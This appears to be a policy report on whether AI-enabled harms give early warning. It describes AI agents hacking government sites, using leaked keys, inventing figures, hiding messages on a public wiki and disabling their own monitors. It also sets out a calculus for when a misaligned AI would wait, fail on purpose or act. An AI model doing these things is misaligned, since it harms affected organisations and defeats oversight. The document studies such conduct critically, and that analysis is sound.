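If the company reported every user the software flagged, police would visit 10,000 harmless people to reach 90 dangerous ones. If human reviewers first cleared 99% of the harmless users but also wrongly cleared 30 of the dangerous ones, the company would make 160 referrals, and 60 of them (38%) would be correct. The police could handle that number, but 40 of the 100 attackers would go unnoticed, including the 10 the software missed.

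Requiring the danger to be imminent excludes people who are still months from carrying out their plans. Early referrals would give the police the most time, but would include more people who were only fantasising.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made the rule more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers the account to the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She writes that under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. O'Leary dates some of this work to "several months" before her letter, so the new rule may have been in force before the shooting. If it was, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, and might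 have told the police about Van Rootselaar in time. The Logic reports that Canada's AI minister later asked OpenAI to recheck a year of flagged messages, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him reassessments had already begun.

OpenAI now has a direct contact at the Canadian federal police, and Altman has apologised for not alerting them. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no earlier figures for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the new rule has increased referrals or how many of the users referred were dangerous. HeadTopics describes all the referrals as concerning credible and imminent attack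 plans, which would be surprising if OpenAI had relaxed the requirement that threats be credible and imminent.

OpenAI may answer some of these questions in its first Community Safety Report. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* says the report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that governments should seek more openness from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. If OpenAI published how many accounts it flagged, reviewed and referred, and what the police found, outsiders could judge whether the rule was missing attackers or sending officers to harmless people's homes. None of this covers people who run open-weight models.

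### Buying the materials

Daniel Park supplied some of the Palm Springs bomber's materials, according to the federal complaint. He allegedly sent the bomber about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, in January 2025 and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that Park had bought the chemical online several times since October 2022. The purchases left traces for more than two and a half years, but the published accounts don't mention any seller raising an alarm.

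A seller would have seen someone buying fertiliser, and the provider of the chat application could have seen Bartkus asking about explosives that same January. As far as is known, nobody connected the two until after the bombing. Park died in custody on 24 June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so the evidence against him will not be tested at trial.

Some biological work has a more specialised checkpoint. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial companies, many of which compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A company that receives a suspicious order has a name, an address and a description of what the person wanted, which is far more than the neighbours at Kameido had. But if the company refuses the order without telling the authorities, the record stays in its files and nobody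 else is warned.

This screening has been largely voluntary, so its coverage depends on which companies take part and how carefully they check. It can also catch only plots that need custom-made DNA, so it would have missed the bombs in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, as well as Aum's anthrax, which the sect grew from an existing vaccine strain. A low number of suspicious DNA orders would therefore be weak evidence of how many people are trying to make weapons.

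### Making the weapon

Cases involving ricin, a poison found in castor beans, show that a weapon can go unnoticed for years. None of those listed in CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) involved an AI. In January 2011 someone found a coffee can of ricin in a foreclosed house in Ohio. It might have stayed hidden if the former owner, Jeff Boyd Levenderis, had kept the house. He first told the FBI it was ant poison, then admitted that he had made it ten years earlier. A court later convicted him of possessing it for use as a weapon.

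In another case, Roger Von Bergendorff went to hospital with breathing problems on 14 February 2008, and ricin was found in his Las Vegas hotel room eight days later. His cousin had known about the ricin and could have reported it before Von Bergendorff fell ill, but he told nobody and received two years' probation for his silence.

Both men succeeded in making something. Most people who attempt more difficult biological work would probably fail, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how often in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus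 was a harmless type often used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed.

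The AI seemed to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants reached the step with AI than without it. In growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

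Of the 153 participants, 144 (94%) did not complete the core tasks. The researchers know this because they stored the chat logs and search histories and tested the samples that participants handed in. Someone who failed in the same way at home would throw away some dead cells or a tube of useless liquid, and nobody else would have a reason to ask about it. If AI mainly helps beginners start and get partway, it could increase the number of these private failures without making them easier to see.

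### Why the trial is a weak guide to attackers

The trial probably made the work easier than it would be for a novice acting alone. The participants started with a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, including ready-made DNA fragments. A real attacker would first have to obtain all of that, and might fail or alert a supplier while trying. The tasks were separate and some were simplified, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not carried out a whole project. The researchers also used models without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some requests from the public.

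Other features of the study made the task harder. Participants could work only in four-hour sessions, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice. Most were undergraduates taking part for pay, whereas an attacker might have scientific training, a strong motive and several years. Developers have also released much more capable models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The study shows that beginners can fail in large numbers without producing anything an outsider would notice, but its 94% failure rate can't be applied to real attackers.

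### Releasing it

People notice an explosion at once, and if a biological release makes people ill, some of them will usually see a doctor. Health officials can then recognise an outbreak within weeks, as they did with the anthrax letters of 2001 and the contaminated salad bars in Oregon.

Some public health laboratories also test sewage for genetic material from viruses and bacteria shed by infected people. This can reveal a spreading infection before many patients have seen a doctor. It works only where someone takes samples and tests them for the right organism, and it can't show whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. A poison such as ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so sewage testing would be of little use for detecting it.

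Hospitals and sewage laboratories can detect a release only if it infects people. Otherwise, no patients arrive and the sewage does not change. Expanding these systems would speed up the response to an attack that succeeds, even on a small scale, but would reveal very few of the attempts that fail completely.

Checks on the weapon itself can catch failures that medical surveillance can't. In November 2003, US officials intercepted a letter containing ricin on its way to the White House, before it could hurt anyone. CNN reported that law enforcement sources spoke about the letter on 3 February 2004, a day after ricin turned up in a senator's mailroom. Anyone who first heard about the letter that day heard too late to be warned before the mailroom discovery.

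### Many steps, or one private room

Some people expect weapons attempts to reveal themselves because the work takes so many steps. An attacker has to find information, buy equipment, practise and transport the result, and someone could notice at any point. If each step carried an independent 10% chance of discovery, an attacker who took eight steps would be discovered with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

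The opposing view is that a person working alone on a small scale gives no visible sign until the release. Levenderis's coffee can supports this, and so do the years of fertiliser purchases that raised no reported alarm.

The argument from many steps is sound for large projects such as Aum's, whose buildings, smells and chemical leaks gave neighbours plenty to report. But the calculation assumes that the attacker completes all eight steps. Someone who gives up after two has only a 19% chance of being discovered. Attempts that fail early are therefore the least likely to be found, and most people in Hong and colleagues' trial failed before the end. The steps also aren't independent, because someone who lives alone and talks to nobody is less likely to be discovered at every step.

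AI could make such isolation easier. Park stayed with Bartkus while the two ran experiments in a garage, and Bergendorff's cousin knew about the ricin. Neither man went to the police, but an accomplice or confidant can. If a chatbot can supply the advice that once had to come from another person, there may be no one to inform on the attacker. The chatbot's provider would then be the most likely to notice a failed attempt, and whether the police heard about it would depend on the provider's rule for referrals.

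## Agents watched only by their developer, or by nobody

When a developer runs agents for its own research, it is both the user and the provider, so usually nobody else has a transcript. If the agents stay on the developer's computers, outsiders see nothing. In the spring of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on a public website, but outsiders still took about three months to learn what the messages were.

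### The messages on DseWiki

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki and used it as a message board for roughly two months. DseWiki is a German-language site about programming, about 25 years old, that anyone could edit. Before that, it had received only about ten edits in 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents apparently had to answer questions by searching the web within a time limit. OpenAI meant them to read websites but not write on them. On the wiki, they left one another answers and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

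This message board was separate from the one in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, but the two appeared at almost the same time. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first test edits, which were on another wiki, to 11 May. An agent left the first known request in Artifactory on 12 May. The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 of their edits in the week from 16 June.

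The wiki's moderator noticed the agents' pages quickly but took them for spam. Willison dates the first clean-up to 2 June, nine days after the agents began posting. In mid-June the agents were adding about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. Agents replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time.

The moderator had much better evidence that AI was involved than the victims of most intrusions do. The accounts called themselves agents, and about half had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name, and a person trying to delete hundreds of unwanted pages has little reason to study them.

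Four independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, worked out in late August what the pages were. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted them to search the internet for stray agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on, and its suggestions included old wikis. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a syndicated Reuters story, explains how they identified who had written the pages. The edits came faster than people could type and concerned narrow technical questions of the sort developers use in tests. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

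The researchers could read only what the agents had posted, and only OpenAI could have the agents' reasoning. In a passage quoted by Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the researchers write that this reasoning would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives.

### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* reports that the researchers found visits on 21 June from addresses linked to OpenAI, and that the agents' activity fell sharply the next day. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that OpenAI knew by then. But in early September, sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which suggests July or August.

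Both could be right. An employee might have found the wiki in June and stopped the agents without telling anyone senior, which would fit how OpenAI handled its early alerts about Artifactory. The training run might also have ended on schedule, though that would be quite a coincidence. A last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July shows that whatever happened in June did not stop every agent.

| Who | What they knew | Since when |
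|---|---|---|
| The wiki's moderator | Somebody was flooding the site with spam | 2 June |
| Someone at OpenAI | Probably that its agents were using the wiki | 21–22 June, inferred from visits to the site |
| OpenAI officials | That the incident had happened | "Weeks" before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources |
| The four researchers | AI agents had written the messages, and they were probably OpenAI's | Late August |
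| The public | The researchers' findings | 4 September |
| The European Commission | The contents of an incident report from OpenAI | By 7 September, exact date undisclosed |

Members of Congress had received a hint a few days before the public did. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them. The footnote could have referred to the wiki, Artifactory or both.

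OpenAI later said it had kept silent because the wiki was not a security incident. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, it said it had historically treated misalignment (a model's failure to follow its developers' intentions) "largely as a research question". This explanation implies that someone at OpenAI had assessed the episode before the researchers published. Reuters reported that people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one.

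The outside investigators who visited OpenAI in August were unlikely to come across the wiki. Casar says the period they could examine began on 26 June, four days after the main activity stopped, and Wijk and colleagues list the earlier training incidents as outside their scope.

Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. That is possible, but OpenAI would have had only 19 days, from 22 June to the break-in on 11 July, to disclose it and change its tests. In those weeks its staff twice found agents misusing Artifactory, and the tests continued or soon resumed. Another example might have changed their minds, especially if outsiders had been asking questions, but OpenAI already had similar evidence and did not understand its importance.

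### Other sites, most of them untraced

After the researchers published, others began looking for agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of a few posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not connected most of the sites to any company. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that some of the activity happened before the period covered in the original report and some happened after.

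According to TechSpot, OpenAI told reporters that its own wider review had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot describes the messages on the other sites as closer to spam than to hacking. That description seems fair for the sites the volunteers have found, but they could find only public sites that had kept the agents' messages. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

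The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own systems and found unauthorised test edits by agents linked to OpenAI and a failed attempt to break into a public note-taking tool, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). Readers never saw the edits. The agents also sent millions of automated queries, which may have led to an outage in May.

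Wikimedia would almost certainly have noticed an outage, but it didn't publicly connect the outage with OpenAI's agents until October. Automated traffic would not have seemed unusual at the time, since bots had already accounted for 65% of Wikimedia's most demanding traffic in 2025. If the agents did cause the outage, Wikimedia noticed the problem immediately but took about five months to attribute it to them.

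### Failures inside the company

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had been working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Against its instructions, it had posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Anyone could have seen that post, but it would probably have looked like another entry because contestants normally share their work on GitHub. To recognize it as a failure, an outsider would have needed to know that OpenAI had told the model not to post there.

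Outsiders had even less to notice in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. Without that report or a statement from OpenAI, the public might have noticed only that an expected product had not appeared, and companies delay products for many reasons.

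OpenAI has begun to publish more about such behaviour. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, announced a voluntary reporting system and came with six reports. In one incident, which OpenAI discovered on 25 May according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model used someone's exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. The model could not get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

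The user would have seen an ordinary answer, and the key's owner would have seen at most an ordinary request. The public learned about the incident 16 weeks after OpenAI discovered it. Another incident, discovered on 9 August, became public five and a half weeks later.

Under its new reporting framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. There is no deadline for complex cases, which probably include the most serious ones. OpenAI also decides what to publish.

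OpenAI warns that the six reports don't show how often its models misbehave. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an unnamed employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Casar had asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally used model had exceeded its authority, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone. As of 2 September, OpenAI had not answered. Dividing the second number by the first would give the share of detected cases that OpenAI discloses.

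### Tests that a model may recognise

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in internal tests. Good results would have been harder to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to results published in 2025.

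Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. In this simplified example, a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't, while a safe model always behaves well. If *r* is the chance that the model recognises a given test, then after one clean result the probability that the model is dangerous is

0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9)

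If the model recognises 2% of tests, a single clean result lowers the estimated danger from 10% to 0.2%. If it recognises 20.6%, the estimate falls only to 2.2%. If it recognised 90%, the developers would learn almost nothing from a clean result, because the estimate would still be 9.1%.

More tests help if the model's chance of recognising each one is independent of whether it recognises the others. If that chance is 20.6%, a second clean test would bring the danger below 0.5%. But tests often share features, such as the same invented companies or suspiciously convenient temptations. A model that recognises one may recognise most of them, so twenty similar tests might be little better than one.

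The 20.6% figure comes from a single experiment and can't be applied to other models. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were being tested and broke the rules to pass. Test awareness hides bad behaviour when a model treats the test as a check on its conduct, but may encourage bad behaviour when the model treats the score as all that matters.

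Researchers usually measure test awareness by looking for signs of it in what a model writes while reasoning. This method is less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A low measured rate of test awareness in such a model could mean that it seldom recognises tests, or that it recognises them without saying so in writing.

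### Would a dangerous system wait?

Recognising a test matters most in the case that worries people who expect no warning. They imagine a system that has a goal people would block if they knew about it. If it tried early and failed, its developer would shut it down or retrain it, so a system able to judge its chances would behave well until it could succeed. Weaker systems would still fail visibly, but people would learn from them only how weak systems fail. *Will there be warning shots?* reaches the same conclusion about the most capable systems.

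The argument depends on how the system's chances change over time. Let *p* be its chance of success now, *q* its chance later, and *s* the chance that it, or a successor with the same aims, is still running by then. If all it cares about is eventual success, and a failed attempt ends its chances, it does better to act now only when

*p* > *s* × *q*

If an AI system's harmful attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding now and a 60% chance later, and the system has a 50% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it waits. But developers replace their models often, and critics of the argument think this would force a dangerous system to act early. If the system had only a 5% chance of lasting, waiting would give it a 3% chance of success. It would do better to act now, though it would fail 19 times out of 20.

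This reply holds only if the replacement has different aims. Developers often train a new model with much the same methods and data as the old one, so a system might reasonably expect its successor to share its aims and could leave the attempt to that successor.

Critics also point out that AI systems have uneven abilities. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at predicting what people will notice. In the example above, a model that estimated its chance of success at 40% when it was really 5% would act too soon. The agents on DseWiki look like evidence of this unevenness. They found an ingenious way to communicate, then signed their messages with OpenAI's name on a page anyone could read. They may have been careless, or indifferent to being seen by strangers.

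The critics' remaining argument is that there will be many systems, and only one of them has to misjudge its chances for people to get a warning. If each of 100 dangerous systems had an independent 1% chance of acting too soon, the probability that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But copies of one model have the same training and would tend to make the same judgement, so 100 copies would provide little more warning than one. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, since nearly all the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined in. Casar notes that none of them alerted a human. Models from different companies would probably differ more, so the argument is stronger for many developers than for many copies of one model.

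### What the 2026 incidents can settle

In these incidents, the agents were trying to pass a test or finish a task, not to take power, and on DseWiki they had limited time. An agent with a short time limit gains nothing from waiting until next year. Its *s* in the formula is close to zero, so even a tiny chance of success now is worth taking. Both sides would expect such agents to act immediately and messily, so these incidents are not evidence against strategic waiting.

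Blumenthal and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describe agents that tried to avoid detection or weakened their own monitoring. These incidents weaken the reassuring idea that an AI would have no reason to hide anything from the people in charge. OpenAI says it has not yet found a satisfying explanation for the cases involving the monitors. Still, an agent that hides its conduct to finish a coding job is very different from one that behaves well for a year in order to seize power later. The second needs an aim that lasts beyond the job, and the published accounts contain no good evidence of one.

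David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that people keep treating such incidents as something to work out later, although the AI involved in the next one will be smarter. He is right that the next system may be more careful. But counting takeover attempts can't show whether dangerous systems are waiting to act, because there would also be no attempts if no such systems existed. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing how a model behaves when it thinks people are watching with how it behaves when it thinks they are not. OpenAI's model for long tasks will be a better subject for this research than an agent answering timed questions, because it has more opportunity to delay an action.

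### Staged failures

In a more elaborate version of the waiting argument, the system fails on purpose. It might bungle a break-in so that its developer concludes it can't hack, or misbehave in a way that a simple fix appears to cure. People would see the failure, investigate it and draw the conclusion it was staged to produce. They would have completed every step from trace to recognition, but be less prepared than before.

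People can draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, readers could reasonably have blamed criminals for an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Nobody had planned that mistake, though. To cause one deliberately, a system would have to predict how engineers, journalists and governments would react, and the critics expect early systems to lack that kind of judgement about people.

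Staging a failure is also risky for a system with something to hide, because failures make people search. The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records and led four outsiders to an obscure German wiki. The system could more safely do slightly worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills, because that produces a low score and no incident.

No model is known to have failed on purpose in the published 2026 incidents, although a successful deception would look like an ordinary failure. Investigators could compare a model's performance on the task it failed with its performance on similar tasks where it would gain nothing by failing. For an unreleased model, only the developer and people it gives access to can run that comparison.

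## The Medicare portal: from a known incident to a public warning

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered the intrusion about eight weeks later, while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, and took another four weeks to tell the agency that runs the site. The public learned of it on 24 September, Australian time. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, so its disclosure is documented in unusual detail.

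### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was training the agent, an experimental model, to answer research questions from published statistics, not testing its ability to hack. One question asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, the model had trouble finding the figures and then found a way into non-public parts of the site.

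Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI described the flaw to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks.

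The model saw no patient records because, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains, the portal doesn't hold any. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The later account is probably accurate, since OpenAI had more time to check and no reason to make the intrusion sound worse. Services Australia needed to know about any stolen credentials so that it could replace them before someone used them.

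OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, first described those visits as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But in a statement four days later, OpenAI said agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. It also said a model had received internal settings and logs at the New South Wales crime-statistics bureau.

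### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI says it identified the Australian activity in mid-August. This matches the documents released by the government, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August, which could be the same day in a different time zone. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI waited three months after detecting the intrusion, but the newsletter seems to have counted from the intrusion itself.

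Transluce, an independent research laboratory, published less direct evidence on the question in September. Its researchers released records of web requests that they attribute to AI agents, and they link some of these requests to the agents that had used DseWiki as a message board. Thousands of the requests stopped on the same day in June as the main activity on the wiki. If someone at OpenAI stopped the agents that day, then OpenAI had a reason to ask what else they had been doing, two months before it says it found the Medicare intrusion. But Transluce's records don't show that anyone at OpenAI had read the transcript about Medicare before August.

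| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | 55 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
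| 14 September | Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, meets senior Australian officials | 88 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports on misaligned models, none about Australia | 90 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 93 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

Detection took 55 of the 97 days. OpenAI took another 29 to notify the agency, and the Australian government took the last 13 to tell the public. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, writes that neither Altman nor O'Leary appears to have mentioned the intrusion at their meetings. Altman may not have known about it on 1 September, but the company had emailed Services Australia by the time of O'Leary's meeting.

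### Four weeks of checking the facts

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because unchecked alarms waste other people's time. But after 29 days the email still contained the wrong information about credentials. If OpenAI had told Services Australia that a model had probably entered the portal and that the details were uncertain, the agency could have started checking its own logs in August.

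The email was also easy to overlook. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am to an inbox where members of the public report weaknesses in the agency's websites, and called the problem a "security vulnerability". Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the reported flaw the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. This was a sensible way to handle a tip about a possible flaw, but it would have been a slow response if an intruder had still been inside the system.

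Once the agency had confirmed the flaw, the government had its own reasons to delay telling the public. Publishing the details of a weakness before fixing it helps other attackers. The released messages also show a less creditable concern, that OpenAI would announce the breach before government staff were ready. These reasons justify some delay, but they don't explain why OpenAI told nobody at Services Australia for four weeks.

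At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the government's investigation to examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

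Kwon apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its records, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

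Sometimes the developer can't identify whom to tell. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images on public hosting sites, and that the company has no way to match the images to the users' accounts. The company could therefore reach those users only through a public announcement.

### Failed attacks in a public archive

Transluce published its findings on the day of Albanese's announcement. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used urlquery.net, a free security service, to get around limits on their internet access. Anyone can give the service a web address, and it visits the page and reports what it finds, so an agent that could not open a page itself could have urlquery.net open it. The service made its reports public by default, so the agents left a record of tens of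 thousands of requests, including failed ones.

In three cases, the agents tried to hack a site after failing to get data from it by ordinary means. They attacked the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues link the last two attacks to the agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. At the Australian institute, a Cloudflare firewall blocked the agents, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that they then fetched the file they wanted from a server the institute used for testing. The file was already public.

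Transluce's report does not cover the Medicare intrusion, and its records don't fully match Information Age's timeline. The timeline puts an unsuccessful attempt on the institute before the Medicare intrusion on 18 June, while Transluce's records show attempts two days after the intrusion. The agents may well have tried more than once. Transluce could see only requests that went through urlquery.net, and on 14 June agents tried to register an account there, which would have let them keep their requests private.

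A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts. The targets were a US Department of Education site with data on civil rights in schools, and Library and Archives Canada. The agents used a basic SQL injection against the American site, putting database commands into a request in the hope that the site would run them. Agents had also probed many other government sites aggressively without trying to hack them. The researchers found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information.

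These five failed attempts became known because the agents sent them through public services that kept a record. The earliest clear use of urlquery.net dates from 6 March, more than six months before Transluce's report, and weaker evidence goes back to November 2025.

### What the reporting laws cover

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune after the DseWiki episode that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. They do not seem to cover the Medicare intrusion either.

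California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. To qualify, an incident must involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, and nothing published about the agent suggests it deceived OpenAI.

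New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has happened. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Medicare intrusion might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but a lawyer could also argue that OpenAI didn't have to report it, because the victim was outside the EU, the data were mostly aggregate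 statistics, and OpenAI never offered the model to the public.

Two further cases show the limits of the laws. One is the failed SQL injection against the Department of Education. The other is a hypothetical near-miss in which an agent gains access to the controls of a city's water pumps and could cut off the supply, but leaves without changing anything.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
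|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Time allowed | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| The Medicare intrusion | No | No | Unclear |
| The blocked SQL injection | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Access to the water pumps, no injury | Only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described | Same as California | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

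If these laws had covered the Medicare intrusion and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the first report would have been due on 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 27 August under California's. But a developer could argue that the period had not started because it was still validating the facts. OpenAI used that argument to explain its delay to Australia.

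None of the three systems would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The reports go to regulators in California, New York and the European Union, who may pass them on but have no duty to warn a foreign agency about its own website. A rule requiring the developer to contact the affected organisation would do more than any of these deadlines to help a victim that hasn't noticed the incident. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome this.

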